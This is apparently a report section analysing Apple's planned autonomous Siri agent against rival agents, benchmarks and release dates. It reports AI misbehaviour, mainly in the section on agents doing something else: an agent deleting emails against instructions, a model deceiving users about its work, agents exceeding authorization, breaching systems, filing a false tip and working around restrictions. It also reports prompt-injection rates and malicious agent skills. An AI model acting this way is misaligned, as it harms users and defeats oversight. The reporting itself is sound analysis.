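Apple published more from this research in February 2026, in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026). According to heise online's *Apple Study*, people preferred an agent they could understand to a more powerful one they could not. That fits Ternus's condition that users must understand the risks before Siri gets agentic tools. But people trying an agent for an hour or so may want more explanation than they would after a month of successful use.

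### Hostile text

The best-known measurements of indirect prompt injection, in which text an agent reads misdirects it, come from tests of agents that operate web browsers. In August 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, with 123 attacks. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a different test with a more persistent attacker. Defences can therefore help a great deal, but these figures are a year or more old and come from a company testing its own product.

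Even a 1% success rate matters when attacks are easy to repeat. If each attack succeeds independently at that rate, someone who receives 100 of them has a 63% chance that at least one will work. Limits on what the agent may send or spend therefore remain useful even with a better model, because they still apply after an attack succeeds.

The main iPhone tests, by Jang and colleagues and by Ning and colleagues, measure how well agents do their tasks, not how they respond to attacks. *PhoneHarness* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It includes 30 exploratory tasks on Android-style safety questions, such as whether an agent refuses, asks for confirmation or avoids side effects in sensitive situations. But an agent could do well on those tasks and still follow instructions in a malicious email.

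### What the laboratory leaves out

The $15,621 in the checking account of Jordan Avery, iOSWorld's fictional user, is not real, so an agent that pays the wrong person only loses a point. Jang and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that agents are ready for real devices and data. They mention messages to the wrong contact and unintended purchases as possible harms.

Accounts are also simpler in a test. Duan and colleagues used real apps, but on virtual iPhones that were already signed in, and they could restore a phone to its saved state in about ten seconds, which nobody can do with a bank account. Their training gave the agent partial credit if it did everything else correctly but was stopped by a paywall or a bot check, although the user's task would still be unfinished.

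Simulated apps stay the same until a researcher changes them, while real shops redesign their pages, run out of stock and add new login checks. iOSWorld also leaves out tasks centered on web browsing, but an agent seeking the refund would need to use the web wherever a shop or courier has no suitable app.

The simulated user in iPrefBench is also unusually convenient, because it answers every question and never speaks first. A real user might ignore a question for three days, or call the shop and accept the store credit without telling Siri. They might also pick up the phone while the agent is using it. An agent that works by tapping the screen would then have to stop or share the display, unless Apple let it run in the background.

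## What rival agents do in public use

Several companies already sell agents that keep working after the user has left. MacDailyNews names three that Apple reportedly wants to match: ChatGPT Dots from OpenAI, Muse from Meta, and Grok Bot from SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX. All three are a few months old, and most of what is known about them comes from their makers.

### ChatGPT Dots

OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each dot has its own computer and browser on OpenAI's servers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A user can start a job in ChatGPT and discuss it with the same dot in Slack or Microsoft Teams. Because the work happens on a server, it can continue while the user's phone is locked or out of battery.

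OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot* describes an assistant that takes a goal and makes progress on it between conversations, which is the goal tracking that Gurman's newsletter focuses on. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example close to the refund followed for a month. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The example doesn't cover problems that could come after the request, such as the shop losing the paperwork or offering store credit.

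Since December 2, dots have been able to sign in to some websites with the user's saved logins. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves a login once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. The login can come from the password manager on an iPhone, so an iPhone owner may already be able to let OpenAI's agent into their account with the shop that owes them money, but OpenAI has not published a list of supported websites.

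OpenAI's approval rules resemble the three levels that raters used in Apple's 2024 study of risky actions. A dot can do background research on its own using read-only tools. OpenAI has designed it to ask before making a payment or booking. Users must do the most sensitive things themselves, such as changing a password or transferring money. They can also write Custom Rules that block an action or make the dot ask first. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

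These rules would cover much of the refund example. The dot could read the courier's tracking page on day 3 without asking. It is less clear what would happen on day 20, when the shop wants proof of delivery and the only proof is a photo that shows the user's address. Sending the photo is neither a payment nor a booking. A Custom Rule could probably cover it, but the user would have to anticipate the problem.

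Dots share memories with ChatGPT, and according to OpenAI's help pages, as quoted by Xcelcor, users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". If the dot's memory still listed $120 as the goal after the user had accepted $108, the user could tell the dot about the mistake but couldn't find and correct the figure in its memory. They might notice the problem in the Activity view, which lists the steps the dot has taken in each task.

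The privacy terms also differ from Apple's. On personal plans, OpenAI may use a dot's actions and data from connected apps for training unless the user turns that setting off. A dot works for days on a company's computers while signed in to the user's accounts. If Apple copied that design, it would find it harder to keep Ternus's promise that nobody can access Siri AI users' data.

Dots come with paid ChatGPT plans. At first, OpenAI offered Dots to individual users only on the expensive Pro plan, and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent 'Dots'* (2026) links to a Bloomberg report that mentions a new $500 tier. About nine weeks later, OpenAI added the cheaper Plus plan and opened Dots to individual users in those European markets. mobiFlip's remark that current agents are missing from the European Union is therefore no longer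 true of Dots.

### Muse and Grok Bot

Meta launched Muse a few weeks before OpenAI launched Dots. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of a report by the newsletter Platformer, describes Muse as an agent that consumers can use for free. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions.

That gives Meta a good reason to make Muse reliable at buying things. It has less reason to perfect the refund task, which earns no commission and might cancel the one Meta earned on the shoes. Apple already earns money from devices and may sell larger Siri AI allowances, so it could afford to treat shopping and complaints more equally. It could also charge commissions, as in the earlier food delivery example.

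SpaceXAI released Grok Bot as an early beta on August 11, 2026. *Introducing Grok Bot* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes bots that share a cloud computer, sign in to the user's tools and come back when something needs approval. They can work in apps and websites that offer no convenient interface for other software. This means they don't depend on every developer declaring actions, but they have to handle pages designed for people.

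A user can teach a bot a job by doing it while the bot follows along. According to 凤凰网, SpaceXAI says the bot remembers each step, learns when to interrupt its user, and should later take on work before anyone asks. This might suit someone who returns clothes every week, but it would help less with a one-time dispute, because the user has no routine to demonstrate.

Several bots can also divide up a job. In *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*, 龙 describes a chief bot that coordinates others responsible for tasks such as an inbox, expenses or hiring. Apple's job listing also calls for an agent that can coordinate subagents. SpaceXAI's sales staff reportedly have bots find potential customers and draft emails overnight, then review the drafts in the morning and decide what to send.

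Grok Bot was available only with the more expensive plans at launch. Elon Musk said that SpaceXAI would widen the test after fixing basic problems. Eleven days after the release, GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is here for more subscribers* (2026) reported that the company had extended it to more plans for Grok and for the coding tool Cursor. In early September, GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers* (2026) reported an enterprise release with controls over access, networks and auditing. Apple updates Siri much more slowly, and it would have less room to fix basic problems after releasing an agent on hundreds of millions of phones.

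The table compares these products with the abilities the press has reported for the planned agent. The entries for Dots and Grok Bot come mainly from their makers' descriptions. Those for Muse rely more on press reports, including Gurman's short description of all three products.

| Reported for the planned agent | ChatGPT Dots | Grok Bot | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating apps | Connects to more than 4,000 apps | Signs in to the user's tools and uses them as a person would | Acts in the user's apps and can control a Mac |
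| Using websites and services | Has its own browser and can sign in to some sites | Uses websites from its cloud computer | Can take part in purchases |
| Keeping track of a goal | Works on a goal between conversations | Remembers conversations and follows up on unfinished work | Keeps track of goals, according to Gurman |
| Working out the next step | Suggests the next step or takes it | Divides a job among several bots | Works out what has to happen next, according to Gurman |
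| Long tasks without supervision | Continues in the cloud | Continues in the cloud | Continues without a new command for each step, according to Gurman |

Every ability reported for Apple's agent therefore has a counterpart in a product people can already use. This makes the plan believable, but the table compares only descriptions, and agents with the same description may differ greatly in how often they finish a job.

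### Google's agents and OpenClaw

Google's agent is much closer to the kind of screen operation Siri might need. In February 2026, Google announced a beta feature that lets its Gemini assistant order a ride or prepare a food order in selected Android apps. It launched first on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and Google's Pixel 10 phones in the United States and South Korea. Gemini operates the app in a virtual window on the phone, so the user can do something else meanwhile. Apple could use a similar method to keep the agent and the user from needing the same screen, since it also controls both the phone and its operating system.

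These jobs show that a phone maker can let an AI model operate other companies' apps. But they usually end within minutes, so we can learn little from them about a task that stays open for a month. Google's Tasks agent, which can call a business, is a closer rival to Dots.

OpenClaw is an open-source program that Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, first published in November 2025 under another name. The user installs it on a computer, connects it to an AI model and gives it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp. It keeps notes in ordinary text files and can run at regular intervals to check for tasks. The program is free, but most users pay an AI company for the model. According to Milan, Gurman said in June that Apple might eventually compete with it.

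Many people have run OpenClaw on a spare Mac mini, which may be what Federighi meant when he spoke of people trying agents on Apple hardware in controlled environments. The owner decides what the program can access and how often it needs approval. That freedom appeals to experts, but Apple can't expect most iPhone owners to set up a permission system themselves.

### What reviews and popularity show

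Casey Newton of Platformer gave Dots a limited test before writing about them in September. His dot declined a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. For an insurance form, it found the office lease, looked up information on city websites and checked budget documents. Newton was more impressed with Dots than with the other agents he had tried.

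The insurance form is the most relevant of these jobs because the dot had to combine facts from several places, which the best model in iOSWorld often failed to do in simulated iPhone apps. Newton's dot had a newer model and its own computer, so its good result does not contradict the benchmark. The result is also from one person's experience with a few office jobs, none of which had to stay open for weeks.

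Muse has the clearest sign of popularity. It ranked second among free apps in Apple's store on November 19, so a great many people were downloading it. The ranking does not measure how many of them kept using it or how many refunds it recovered. It is also weak evidence of how many people would pay for an agent, because Muse is free and Meta promotes it heavily.

The makers know much more because they can see how often users cancel a task, correct it or take over, but they choose which figures to publish. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* advertises agents "built to handle everything", but the company requires users to transfer money themselves. SpaceXAI quotes a happy early user who compares Grok Bot to a new colleague. A fairer measure would be the share of all standing tasks, including those users abandoned, that an agent finished correctly over a month.

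### When agents do something else

One of the best-known failures involved OpenClaw. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, said the agent had begun deleting emails from her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction when it did.

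The same could happen to an agent that tracks a refund for a month, because it also has to condense or omit old messages. The software should therefore store an instruction such as "don't send anyone my address" outside the conversation and enforce it as a rule. OpenAI's Custom Rules seem to follow this principle. Yue's trouble with the phone is also a reason to give Siri a stop button that works from any of the user's devices.

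OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, have also caused problems. Like Apple's App Skills, they are written instructions that an agent reads and follows. In early 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public directory and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. Apple reviews apps before it sells them, which should keep out many malicious skills, but reviewers may find a harmful sentence in long instructions harder to spot than harmful code.

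An agent can also misreport its work. The day before OpenAI launched Dots, it announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. OpenAI built Dots on the earlier GPT-6 Astra instead. A false report would be especially harmful in a standing task. If an agent falsely claimed on day 17 that it had written to the shop, the user might wait two more weeks before finding out.

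TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* cites OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra never did more than it was authorized to do, while its predecessor overstepped 48% of the time when run without safeguards. This is a large improvement, but how much a score of zero shows depends on the number and difficulty of the tests. An agent that oversteps in 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests (0.99³⁰⁰).

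TechRepublic also reports that OpenAI paused development after its agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra was not involved, and the breach happened more than two months before Dots went on sale. The breach is a reason to limit what an agent can access, but it is not evidence that Dots breach systems when customers use them.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The report covered tests and the company's internal use, not a consumer product. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

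In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

In most of the cases Anthropic described, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A good agent needs some of this persistence. If the courier's tracking page is down, Siri should look for the delivery notice in Mail. But if the shop's website blocks automated visitors, Siri should not pose as a person to get in. Both look to the agent like a failed step, and it has to work out which obstacles it may go around.

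Anthropic's openness makes its models look worse than those of a company that doesn't disclose similar cases or never looks for them. News coverage is uneven too. If a million people each gave an agent five jobs a week and 1% went wrong, there would be 50,000 failures a week, and newspapers might report two. We therefore can't infer how often agents fail from the number of published incidents, and a month without headlines wouldn't mean they had become reliable.

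Apple will have the same difficulty as Anthropic in testing its agent. It can't learn from a simulated shop how Siri handles real customer service, but any test on a real website could send a stranger a complaint, an order or a false report.

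## Past Siri deadlines and the fall 2027 date

On June 10, 2024, Apple first showed a Siri that could use personal context, understand what was on the screen and act in apps. Apple said these abilities would arrive over the following year. The public got them 27 months later, on September 14, 2026, when Siri AI came out as a beta.

9to5Mac's *Bloomberg* (2025), which summarizes a report by Gurman, lists the internal targets that Apple missed in the first year. The table combines these targets with the later dates.

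| Date given | Source | What was due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple | The new abilities, over the following year | Missed |
| June 2025, looking back | Unnamed sources | Internal targets of fall 2024, early 2025 and May 2025 | All missed |
| March 2025 | Apple | The same abilities "in the coming year" | Met only if the phrase meant 2026 |
| June 2025 | Unnamed sources | iOS 26.4, around March 2026 | Missed by about six months |
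| June 2025 | Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak | 2026 | Met |
| February 2026 | Unnamed sources | Not ready for iOS 26.4 | Correct |
| May 2026 | Unnamed sources | A redesigned Siri with its own app in iOS 27 | Correct |
| June 2026 | Apple | Siri AI in fall 2026 | Met, as a beta in English |
| November 2026 | Unnamed sources | Wider control of Apple's own apps in December | Still in testing in early December |

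Three of the reports based on unnamed sources made predictions that can now be checked, and two were right. Gurman published those two shortly before the events they concerned. The wrong one, about iOS 26.4, made its prediction nine months ahead. Gurman's November 8 newsletter came about ten months before the likely release of iOS 28, so the iOS 26.4 report is the closest comparison.

Apple may have missed a target for iOS 26.4 that Gurman had described correctly. The same June 2025 report mentioned a chatbot-like app that could use the open web, and Apple released a similar Siri app a year later. The report also mentioned plans for a proactive, always-on "copilot", which has not appeared. The idea behind the planned agent is therefore at least a year and a half old.

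Apple set five successive targets for the new Siri and met only the last. All five belonged to one project, and the same engineering problems probably caused several of the misses, so this record does not mean a new target has a one-in-five chance. Apple's public dates became more reliable after 2024, partly because they became vaguer, and a date like "2026" is much easier to meet than one like "March".

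The evidence for a 2027 date has become somewhat stronger since November 8, when it was only Gurman's belief. Lange (2026), in *Bloomberg's Mark Gurman Says Apple Is a Year Behind on AI Agents*, quotes him as saying in a podcast released on December 4, "They are hoping to get one out before the end of next year". Gurman now attributes the date to Apple, but only as a hope, and the end of 2027 is more than three months after iOS 28 should come out.

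### Why the overhaul took so long

Rockwell explained the delay to reporters in June 2026, saying Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground, rebuilt it from the ground up" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*).

His account fits what unnamed sources had told Gurman a year earlier. According to 9to5Mac, Apple had first tried to combine the old Siri with a new system, and the combination failed about a third of the time. A request such as setting an alarm for two hours before a mother's flight lands would require the new system to find the flight and the old one to set the alarm, and it could fail at the handover. In June 2025, Federighi said publicly only that the work "needed more time to reach our high quality bar".

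Apple should not have to repeat that rebuild for an agent. On the November 2 earnings call, Ternus described Siri AI as "primarily request-based today" but said its architecture left room to expand, much as Rockwell had said in June.

But the rebuild was already under way in June 2025, and Apple still missed its target of releasing the new Siri in iOS 26.4 the following spring, reportedly because of accuracy problems. An autonomous agent would have to be even more reliable than that version of Siri.

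Gurman thinks Apple now has to rebuild iOS itself for agents. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Has 'Pushed Back' on 'Fundamentally Rebuilding iOS'* (2026) reports that Federighi has resisted this inside the company, and that Apple began discussing how to respond to agents only this year. Federighi's resistance may help Apple meet the 2027 date, because Apple could add an agent to the current iOS much sooner than it could finish a new operating system, although the result might be more limited.

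### Pressure from Ternus

The main reason to expect Apple to move faster this time is its new chief executive, John Ternus. Rechsteiner (2026) relays in *Bericht* Gurman's account of a private meeting in which Ternus told Federighi to speed up the software roadmap and quickly go beyond the minimum improvements to Siri. Ternus was reportedly frustrated that Apple was treating AI less urgently than its competitors were.

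Gurman's sources describe Federighi as skeptical of AI, with concerns about privacy, security and jobs. They also say he often keeps arguing until the other side gives up. This is one side's view of a dispute between two executives. Quintet (2026) points out in *Apple's New CEO Isn't Satisfied With Siri's AI Progress* that Federighi helped deliver the new Siri after years of delays.

Federighi reportedly plans 12 to 18 months ahead. If so, Ternus was asking him to change a plan for September 2027 already in progress, which is harder than adding an agent to a plan for 2028.

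This is also the second such intervention in two years. MacDailyNews' *The wake-up call* (2026) describes a meeting in early 2025 at which top executives, without Tim Cook, acknowledged how far behind Apple was in AI. iClarified's *Apple Held Secret Meeting to Address AI Crisis and Siri Delays [Report]* (2026) credits that meeting with the change in Siri's leadership. The change worked, but the public waited about a year and a half for the result. A similar wait after Ternus's meeting would end in spring 2028. Apple could be quicker this time because it starts from a much better Siri, but it may lose Rockwell, who led the rebuild. Quintet reports that he is considering leaving his post, or Apple altogether, next year.

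### Six weeks of development, two of integration

Apple has reportedly changed how it develops iOS 28. It divides the work into three eight-week milestones, called M1, M2 and M3 (mobiFlip, *Apple iOS 28*, 2026). Engineers normally spend four weeks writing new features and four weeks combining them into one working system. For M1, they had six weeks to write features and two to combine them (Blake, *Apple’s iOS 28 Development Gets an Early Shake-Up*, 2026). The information comes from Gurman, and Apple has not confirmed it.

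The change gives engineers 50% more time to try ideas. Suppose a team needs five weeks to build a rough version of Siri that remembers a pending refund. Under the old schedule, the team would have to stop before anyone could try the feature, but now it has a week left to find out whether the idea works. Schwarzenbach reports that employees like the change.

This leaves half the usual time to find faults that appear only when the pieces run together. Such faults matter more for an agent than for most features, because an agent uses more parts of the system. A feature that uses three parts has 3 pairs that could interfere with each other, while an agent that uses eight has 28 (*n* parts make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs). Each part may work well alone and the task may still fail. For example, Mail might find the shop's message correctly, but the notification asking for the user's approval might never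 appear because the phone is in a sleep mode.

Apple can still catch these faults later. Blake cautions that the report covers only the first milestone and does not establish that Apple will test less overall. The second milestone, M2, began on November 9. If the milestones follow one another without a break, M3 will end around March 1, 2027, about 14 weeks before the likely preview. Developer and public testing would then run for roughly another 14 weeks after the preview.

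In M2, Apple starts deciding which features will be in the version it shows in June and releases in September. mobiFlip guesses that Apple will work on the agent during M2 and decide shortly before Christmas whether it is feasible. That assumes M2 also has the new six-week development period, which Gurman did not report. Still, Apple will probably make an important decision about the agent around the turn of the year, and outsiders may not learn of it for months.

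### Would fall 2027 be too late?

On November 22, Gurman argued that Apple could lose the competition over agents even if it keeps to its schedule. 凤凰网's *美媒：苹果开发周期约12个月，AI智能体竞争面临落后风险* (2026) gives the argument at length in Chinese. Apple largely settles the features of a big release about 12 months before customers get it, so it cannot easily respond to competitors in the meantime. OpenAI, Meta and others release new models and features several times a week.

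The delay matters partly because people may find it hard to switch agents. Users are already connecting agents to their email, bank accounts and travel bookings, and the agents learn where they like to eat and what they buy. Gurman thinks persuading someone to give up such an agent for a new Siri could be as hard as persuading a longtime iPhone owner to move to Android. Chawake likewise describes agents as the next big ecosystem war.

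Siri's reputation adds to the difficulty. Gurman described a test in which his screen showed a friend's name and the time and place of a meeting. When he asked Siri AI to add the meeting to his calendar, it asked him for the date, time and title. One failure is little evidence of how often Siri gets this right, but people who have had that experience may not want to trust Siri to handle a refund.

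Apple's past offers some evidence against the argument. The new Siri was two years late, but the delay clearly did not drive most iPhone customers away. Lange gives iPhone revenue of $57.58 billion for the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 17% more than the $49 billion Apple reported a year earlier. Siri AI was available for only the last two weeks of that quarter. New phones probably explain much of the increase, though, and customers knew that a better Siri was coming.

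That comparison works less well for agents. An iPhone owner disappointed with Siri in 2025 could use ChatGPT on the same phone and keep everything else. Someone who relies on Dots in 2027 can also keep their iPhone, but Apple may lose its influence over what people do with their phones even if it sells just as many. Gurman accepts that the hardware business would survive.

A better reply is that Apple controls the operating system. It can give its own agent access to Messages and other parts of iOS that outsiders can't reach, and it can make rival agents harder to set up, as it is doing with the stricter warnings in macOS 27.3. This advantage is limited because agents such as Dots do much of their work on a company's servers, where Apple's warnings don't apply.

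Apple can also reach people without persuading them to download anything, and it said in January 2026 that more than 2.5 billion of its devices were in active use. Far fewer could run the planned agent if Apple limits it to recent devices, as it did with Siri AI, or again leaves out the European Union and China. But people tend to use what is already on their phone, and Apple would not be late for those who haven't given a rival agent access to their accounts by the end of 2027, which will probably be most iPhone owners.

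According to Lange, the analyst Anurag Rana says Apple could close the gap within a year by using AI coding tools to rewrite its software. These tools should help, but Apple's competitors have them too. Failures and poor accuracy reportedly caused the earlier delays, and writing code faster does not fix those by itself.

Apple can release Siri features outside its September updates. It added a memory to Siri AI in October, plans to give it wider control of Apple's own apps in December, and will open the same system to other companies' apps in spring. However, 凤凰网 reports that Apple had delayed many of the iOS 27.3 features from September, so the busy December update seems to reflect partly faster development and partly a missed deadline. Apple employees have yet to notice a major difference in how the company operates, according to MacRumors' *Gurman* (2026).

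Gurman's argument is strongest for people who already use agents heavily, since they have the most to lose by switching. It is weaker for everyone else, who may care more about whether Siri can complete a task than about which company offered an agent first.

### Preview, fall release or later update

"Fall 2027" could turn out to be right or wrong in several ways, because Apple often shows a feature well before it releases it.

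A preview in June 2027 would be Apple's first public commitment to the agent, but it would not settle the release date. Users waited 27 months for the Siri features previewed in June 2024 and 14 weeks for those previewed in June 2026. Developers could try Siri AI on the day of the 2026 preview, whereas in 2024 Apple left the new features out of the test software. If Apple presents an agent next June, whether the first developer beta includes it will therefore be a better guide to the release date than the presentation.

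Gurman's latest wording allows for a fall release either in the first version of iOS 28 in mid-September or in one of the updates that follow by December. An agent that arrived in iOS 28.3 in December 2027 would fit the hoped-for timing he described, but people who had expected it with their new iPhone would consider it late.

If Apple missed a September target by six months, as it did with iOS 26.4, the agent would arrive in a March 2028 update. The same delay from an end-of-2027 target would push it to around June 2028, when Apple would normally be presenting iOS 29.

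Apple seems likely to preview some agent features in June, given the hiring and the pressure from Ternus. It is much less likely to release a Siri in September 2027 that can track a refund for a month. More plausibly, it would release a limited agent that fall, perhaps again as a beta in English, and add longer tasks in later updates.
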